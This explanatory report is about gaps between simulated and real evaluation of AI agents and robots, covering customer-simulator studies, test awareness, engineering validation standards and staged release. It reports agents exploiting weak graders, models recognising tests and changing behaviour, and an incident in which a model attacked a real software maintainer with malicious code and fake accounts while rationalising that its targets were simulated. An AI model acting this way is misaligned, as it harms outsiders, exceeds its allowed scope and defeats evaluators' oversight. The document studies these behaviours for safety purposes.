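4. An automatic grader, which often just compares the final database with the expected one.

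The agent attempts many such tasks, and training makes the choices that led to high grades more likely. The agent can learn something false from each part of this setup.

| Part | Common error | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Every request has one right answer | To act when it should refuse or ask |
| Customer | Patient, clear and forthcoming | Not to check what the customer means |
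| Tools | They never fail or respond slowly | To assume that every change went through |
| Grader | It checks only the final record | To neglect explanations, or to break rules on the way |

If 2% of real tool calls fail and a task takes 15 calls, 26% of tasks (1 − 0.98¹⁵) will include at least one failure. An agent trained on tools that never fail has had no practice recovering from one. Agents also exploit weak graders, much as robots exploit physics engines. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

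### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Two 2026 studies measured the effect of the simulated customer directly. Both used τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents that has the same four parts. They kept the agent, tools and grader the same but had people play the customer.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited three groups of people so that each task had three human conversations. It also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks but compared people from four countries.

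| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451, mostly English speakers in the US | About 340, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | 165 (retail and airline) | 18 (retail) |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50% on average, by design |

The 77.8% is the highest result from 31 simulated customers, but the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and nearly half were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once and to try another approach when the agent made a mistake,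 whereas people complained.

Neither using a more capable model nor asking the model to be realistic reliably made simulated customers more realistic. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some of a model's behavior more human-like, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

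### Errors that the average hides

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the average success rate was only about 5 points lower with US participants than with the simulated customer. The differences on particular kinds of task were larger. The researchers had sorted tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and they calculated

gap = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulated customer at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The gap was 15.1 points. Tasks that had never succeeded in simulation succeeded 31% of the time with people, while those that had succeeded 60% of the time did so only 39% of the time.

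Part of this gap comes from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on a later run. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the agent would succeed one time in seven when it retried the tasks it had failed five times with the same simulated customer. The formula would then give a gap of about 8.6 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer. But this effect would lower the 60% level only to 57%, so it does not explain the 39%.

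It also cannot explain the differences between groups of people, who all did tasks from the same pool. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal these differences. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

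The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated ones but only 24% of the human ones, where the customer was usually at fault. A team that studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too little effort on helping the agent deal with misunderstandings.

A weakness of both studies is that their participants were acting out written instructions. A real customer is less likely to forget a refund they want than a paid participant is to overlook the second of two requests on a page. Some of the failures with human participants may therefore come from the role-play, in which case the agents would do better with real customers than they did in these studies.

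### When the grader and the customer disagree

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the automatic grader had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. If both figures are based on the same definition of success, participants were about as likely to judge the agent successful when the grader failed it as when the grader passed it.

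The customers may have been wrong, though, because they could not see the database. An agent that announces a refund without issuing it may leave the customer satisfied and the record wrong. The grader checks the record but not whether the agent explained a refusal properly, and some of τ-bench's expected answers are known to be faulty. A team needs both the grader's results and customers' opinions, and a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for those opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much higher than people did on how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

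### Constructed tasks and paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which a client wanted a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with a differently cut stone. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

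When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The increase comes from both better models and the stronger scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent) that the Center for AI Safety used when it tested newer models.

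High scores on constructed tasks had been poor predictors of success at this kind of work. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed about two-thirds of τ-bench's retail tasks with a simulated customer, yet more than a year later the best agent failed 97.5% of the freelance projects. This difference does not measure the simulation gap, because the freelance projects are also much harder. That would require testing agents on the same tasks in both settings, as in the two customer studies.

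### Do simulation gaps explain uneven usefulness?

AI has transformed programming and mathematics faster than most other work. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that simulation gaps are a large part of the reason. Robots can learn to walk in simulation because a floor is easy to simulate, but hammering depends on forces that a simulator may get slightly wrong. (The robot trials by Jin and colleagues, in which hammering transferred much worse than pressing a bell, fit this.)

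Lee compares programming to walking because code follows the same exact rules in training as in use. The program Lean can also check mathematical proofs automatically. But lawyers and salespeople work with other people, who Lee says are almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

The Remote Labor Index is evidence against a strong version of this argument. No program can reliably check whether a client would accept an architectural drawing or an animation, but agents' scores on such projects rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. The customer studies also found that much of the agents' skill carried over to people. GPT-5.2 scored at most 14 points lower with people than with the most favourable simulated customer, although an error of that size is serious in a safety estimate.

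Lee can reply that index projects come with a written brief and a set of files, so they test little of the negotiation and persuasion that make up most of a salesperson's work. Customer-service conversations are also short and follow fixed rules. A better test of the argument would measure whether the gap between simulated and real performance is larger for tasks that need more human contact. It would also have to separate simulation gaps from other causes of slow adoption, such as firms' caution about legal liability.

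### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a drawer-opening robot, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested, because it can pick up clues such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously tidy database. In April 2026, AISI described an agent it had put in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

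Recognition can bias a test in either direction. An agent that concludes that nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. An agent that concludes that someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual, so the test understates it. Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises a test of its conduct, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without recognition. The measured rate is

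m = a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of the runs as tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the rest. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in 20% of the rest. Testers usually estimate the share of runs the agent recognises from its written reasoning, which may not mention everything that influences its behaviour.

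### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

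The model had described the people it targeted as simulated, so an obvious explanation is that it made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

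With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task with 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are strong evidence against the honest-mistake explanation, because the model's answers changed with the evidence but its behaviour did not. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For instance, it often cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish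 its tasks.

The replays do not establish what the model believed during the incident. Its answers and written reasoning come from the system under investigation, and nobody can verify them independently. The replays were also simulations, so the added statements that everything was real were false, and the model may have picked up signs of this. The explanation based on training is also indirect, because the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Simulated training could contribute because treating people as artificial is never a mistake in an environment where every bystander is artificial.

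Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Are newer models safer or better at spotting tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an attack on an outsider was possible but out of bounds.

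| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

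GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because the model nearly always wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fake. The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while its successors did so much more often.

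They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that its setting is simulated, because models also write this during real work. They cite an OpenAI system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) that reports such reasoning in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. The rate is low, but real tasks far outnumber tests. If a model concluded that it was in a simulation in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real tasks, and did 100 real tasks for every test, about three-quarters of those conclusions would be wrong.

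### Checks against real use

Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by building the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which developers take a representative sample of real conversations, have a new model respond in the same contexts, and measure how often it misbehaves. The contexts are real, so they lack most of the clues that would give away a test. After release, the developers measure how often the model misbehaves in actual use and compare that rate with the predicted one. The method generally predicted the rate better than traditional tests did.

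In a recorded conversation, the customer was replying to whichever model was in use at the time. If the new model asks a different question, the record contains no answer, and a simulated customer has to provide one. Agents that use many tools are harder to test with recorded conversations, because the databases and websites they consulted may have changed. Recorded conversations also contain no examples of uses that only the new model makes possible.

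Trials with people fill some of these gaps. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. If each of these tasks has both a simulated and a human conversation, the team can also correct the simulated average with the paired-trial method described earlier. Because results differed by dialect, the people in the trial should include members of the groups who will use the agent.

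Some faults appear only with the real tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation before trying them on customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But in the simulation, tools that would normally change records return invented responses instead, so the tests cannot reveal slow systems, lost updates or unintended side effects. Nubank relies on live trials for its deployment decisions.

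Once an agent is live, its developers can replay a random sample of its cases in the simulator and compare the outcomes. They should check some of the apparently successful cases with the customers, because a customer who gave up and called instead may look like a success in the agent's records.

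## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for release

A bank can try a new agent on a few customers because a bad conversation usually does little harm. Makers of heart pumps, spacecraft and driverless cars often have to rely on evidence from simulations before they expose anyone to the product. Regulators and engineering bodies have written rules for judging such evidence. The rules generally require more evidence that a simulation is accurate when errors in it could lead to more harm.

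### ASME V&V 40

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its V&V 40 standard for computer models of medical devices in 2018. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues explain that experts had not agreed on how much validation was enough, which made regulators and others slower to accept such models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped develop the standard and later built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

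The same steps can be applied to a robot arm that learned in a physics engine to pick items from warehouse bins:

1. State the question. Will the robot damage fewer than 1 item in 1,000?
2. Define the context of use. The simulator will predict gripping forces on boxes of up to 2 kg, and engineers will measure a sample of them.
3. Rate the model's influence, which is how much of the decision depends on the simulator compared with other evidence.
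4. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision. A dented box matters less than a crushed hand.
5. Set the required evidence before collecting it. A low-risk use might need 10 measured grasps and a high-risk one 200, on items like those in the warehouse.
6. Collect the evidence and decide whether the simulator is adequate for that use.

If the evidence falls short, CMAC's *Stage 7*, a guide for medicine manufacturers, recommends improving the simulator or testing it further. The team can also narrow the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence required, according to slides on the IMAG Wiki.

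ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the framework to part of an artificial knee. The simulation predicts which size is most likely to break, and engineers then test that size for fatigue physically. The physical test limits the simulation's influence but does not remove it, because if the prediction were wrong, engineers would test a stronger size and leave the weakest one untested.

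### NASA's standard

NASA wrote its standard partly in response to the investigation of the 2003 Columbia disaster. During that flight, engineers had assessed damage to the shuttle with a model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit it. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements and suggests a matrix for deciding how strictly to apply them:

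| Influence of the simulation | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Optional | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretion |

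("Discretion" means that project managers decide together with NASA's technical authority.)

A simulation has controlling influence on a decision if it is the only information available, and minor influence if the decision depends mainly on other evidence, such as tests of the real system in its real environment. If an error could kill someone, a project can therefore avoid the full requirements only by obtaining other evidence.

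NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 2 requires a good match with data from a similar system. Level 3 requires a match with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires a match for all outputs over the full range of real operation. Tests of the picking robot with warehouse bins in a laboratory might reach level 3. NASA advises against combining grades for different factors, so excellent code checks cannot make up for missing validation.

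An article by NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, says that NASA's standard prescribes a level of evidence for each level of risk, while V&V 40 leaves that judgement to the organisation. The difference is smaller in the 2024 version of NASA's standard, which lets each project define its own acceptance criteria, subject to the technical authority's approval.

### Rules for automated driving

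The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 is in force for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must submit a "simulation handbook" documenting the data used to fit and check the simulator, the numerical errors, and the uncertainty in the results. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for how closely the simulator must match reality. The manufacturer has to justify how close a match is needed, show that the simulator achieves it, and add safety margins for the remaining uncertainty. The approval authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests.

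The regulation already covered automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added specific safety requirements and tests for it, including a speed limit of 30 km/h. It also made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type a year. In one required scenario, the car must stop before reaching an obstacle placed behind a curve on a ramp. The obstacle is the smallest person-sized one that the system is meant to detect. The authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios.

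The UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the draft Regulation, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, still has to go through each country's own process. UN Regulation No 171 (EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance, already includes principles for judging virtual tests.

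The new UN texts require virtual, track and road testing, as well as a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) quotes a meeting report in which the drafters say they rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits a system that meets more situations than tests can cover, but it gives assessors more to judge. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor's own confirmatory tests could also be virtual.

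### When the system also learned in the simulator

These rules treat simulation mainly as evidence about a product. The FDA guidance covers physics-based models and excludes standalone machine-learning models. ISO guidelines for virtual driving tests cover the test environment but not the driving system. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard. The EU's credibility rules cover how strongly simulated results influence the driving system, which an assessor could interpret as including training, but they do not address whether the driving software was trained in the same simulator used to test it.

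A simulator can pass validation and still greatly overstate how well the policy trained in it performs. Suppose the simulator overstates success by 80 percentage points when the robot grips an item by a thin edge, and is exact for all other grasps. Engineers validate it on random grasps, of which 2% are by a thin edge. They measure an average error of 1.6 points and accept the simulator. But because thin-edge grasps succeed too often in simulation, the policy learns to use them for a quarter of its picks, and its simulated success rate is 20 points too high. The engineers should also validate the simulator on the grasps that the finished policy chooses.

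A pass in the training simulator may therefore say little about safety. Suppose half of the policies that reach the final test are unsafe, and safe ones pass 99% of the time. If unsafe policies pass 95% of the time because they exploit the simulator, a pass raises the probability that a policy is safe from 50% to only

0.99/(0.99 + 0.95) = 51%.

If unsafe policies pass a separate simulator only 40% of the time, a pass there raises the probability to 71%. To get this benefit, the team has to separate more than the two programs' names:

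| What the simulators share | Error that both may miss | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Contact code | Grip that no real finger could get | Use a different physics engine |
| Fitting data | A biased friction measurement | Measure different items with different equipment |
| 3D models of items | Soft bags modelled as rigid boxes | Have another team build the models |
| Role in choosing the policy | A version that happened to suit both simulators | Use the second simulator only after choosing |

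Two simulators built this way can still leave out the same thing, such as tape that sticks boxes together, so real trials remain necessary.

### Staged release

Staged release limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. For the picking robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | Entry condition | What the team measures | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | The simulator is adequate and the emergency stop works | Success, gripping force and damage, in paired trials | Force exceeds the safe limit |
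| Shadow running | Bench targets met on unseen items | Proposed grasps, input alarms and computing delays | Any proposal that would endanger a person |
| Supervised use | Reviewers find the proposals safe | Drops, damage and human interventions | Contact with a person, or too many drops |
| Limited use | Targets met on enough different items, and the fallback works | The same, plus fallback activations | The same, or repeated fallbacks without a known cause |
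| Wider use | Results hold at a second site | Rates for each site and type of item | A site exceeds its limit and returns to supervised use |

In shadow running, the robot receives real camera images and proposes grasps. The team records the proposals without acting on them, and a worker picks the items. This safely reveals unfamiliar inputs and slow software, but it doesn't show whether a proposed grasp would have held. It also misses errors that build up, because the robot never deals with a bin it has disturbed.

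Teams should set numerical stopping conditions in advance. For example, if a robot is allowed to drop 1% of items, the team might stop it after 18 drops in a batch of 1,000. A robot that drops exactly 1% would be stopped by mistake in about 1.4% of batches, while one that drops 2.5% would be stopped in the first batch about 94% of the time.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, moved learned policies from simulation to a crewed jet in its Air Combat Evolution programme. In the programme's simulated contest in August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The agents knew their opponents' exact positions, and the winner favoured head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules restrict because of the risk of collision.

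In December 2022, developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA reported no major problems, but said that some results differed from those in simulation. It did not specify the differences. Safety pilots aboard could switch the agent off, and the aircraft's control system could disconnect experimental software that exceeded set limits.

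By September 2023, the agents were flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

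The programme is good evidence that a team can move a learned pilot into a real aircraft in controlled steps, but much weaker evidence of how often such a pilot fails. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software changes weaken the evidence further, because early flights tested different versions from later ones.

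### Simulated crashes and real roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more real experience to combine with its simulations. In 2021, its researchers reported on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona. They replaced each driver in turn with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

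Fatal crashes are so rare that road tests alone would have taken many years to provide comparable evidence. But the reconstructions began with human drivers' crashes, so they could not reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause. Road data can reveal such crashes. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than they estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The 85% figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and it applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

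### Monitoring after release

The EU rule requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and certain other problems within a month. They must also report each year whether the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with its pre-release assessment. The picking robot's team can keep counting drops and the input alarms described earlier.

Alarm thresholds need to suit the size of the fleet. With the limit of 18 drops per 1,000 picks, one robot making 5,000 picks a day triggers a false alarm about every two weeks. Fifty such robots trigger more than three a day, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. The team could raise the threshold for a single batch and add a second alarm for small increases that persist over many batches. It should also check a random sample of apparent successes, since the robot may not notice that it has crushed an item.

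Counting is too slow for injuries, so the robot also needs a simple fallback controller that can override the learned policy. Suppose the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, a sensor takes 0.1 seconds to trigger the brakes, and the brakes slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second. The arm travels

1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.375 metres

before it stops. This takes 0.4 seconds, in which a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The controller must therefore act while the person is still more than a metre away. It should use its own sensor, because a camera fault could otherwise disable both the policy and the fallback.

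Some changes make earlier evidence invalid:

| Change | Evidence the team must replace | Evidence it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Simulated and real scores | Component tests of the simulator and brakes |
| New simulator version, same policy | Simulated scores and the paired correction | Real trials |
| New gripper or camera | Scores, and simulator tests involving that part | Tests of unaffected parts |
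| New packaging | Results for the items affected | Results for other items |
| New site | Local success rates and alarm thresholds | Force and braking tests, if the equipment is the same |

The team has to record which versions produced each result so that it can tell which results a change affects. The EU rule requires manufacturers to store every simulator version that produced certification data.

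### A worked evidence table

The release decision also depends on what the system would replace. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes weighing the expected harm from a model's errors against its benefits and the risks of existing practice. A robot that damages a few items might still be worth using if it spares workers from back injuries.

The table uses invented results for a picking robot in one warehouse. The robot trained only in simulation, handles items of up to 2 kg, and works near people.

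| Claim | Simulated evidence | Real evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator predicts gripping forces | Results barely change with a shorter time step | 200 grasps: errors under 10% for boxes and 45% for soft bags | Accept for boxes, exclude soft bags |
| The policy learned its task | 99% success on 20,000 held-out picks, and 96% on the worst group of items | Not needed for this claim | Accept |
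| Real bins resemble simulated ones | 5% of new simulated images trigger the alarm, as designed | 9% of 5,000 shadow-running images trigger it, mostly because of clear plastic | Send clear plastic to a worker |
| The team has looked for blind spots | A second simulator with different contact code finds no new failures | Bench trials reveal that tape can stick two boxes together | Add a separate weight check after each lift |
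| At least 93% of picks succeed | 98.8% success on 10,000 additional picks | 300 pairs with different items: 96% real success, 99% simulated | Accept: corrected estimate 95.8%, 95% interval about 94% to 98% |
| The robot damages fewer than 1 item in 1,000 | None, because the simulator does not model breakage | No damage in 1,200 supervised picks, so the upper limit is 0.25% (the 3/n rule) | Not shown: exclude fragile items and continue to at least 3,000 clean picks |
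| The arm stops before reaching a person | Not used | Certified scanner and brakes; the longest of 60 test stops was 0.33 metres | Accept with the one-metre safety distance |
| The team will notice if performance worsens | Simulated faults trigger the alarms | Staff receive and answer test alarms on every shift | Stop after 18 drops in 1,000 picks |

On this evidence, the team could begin limited use with sturdy boxes in this warehouse, with workers handling everything else.
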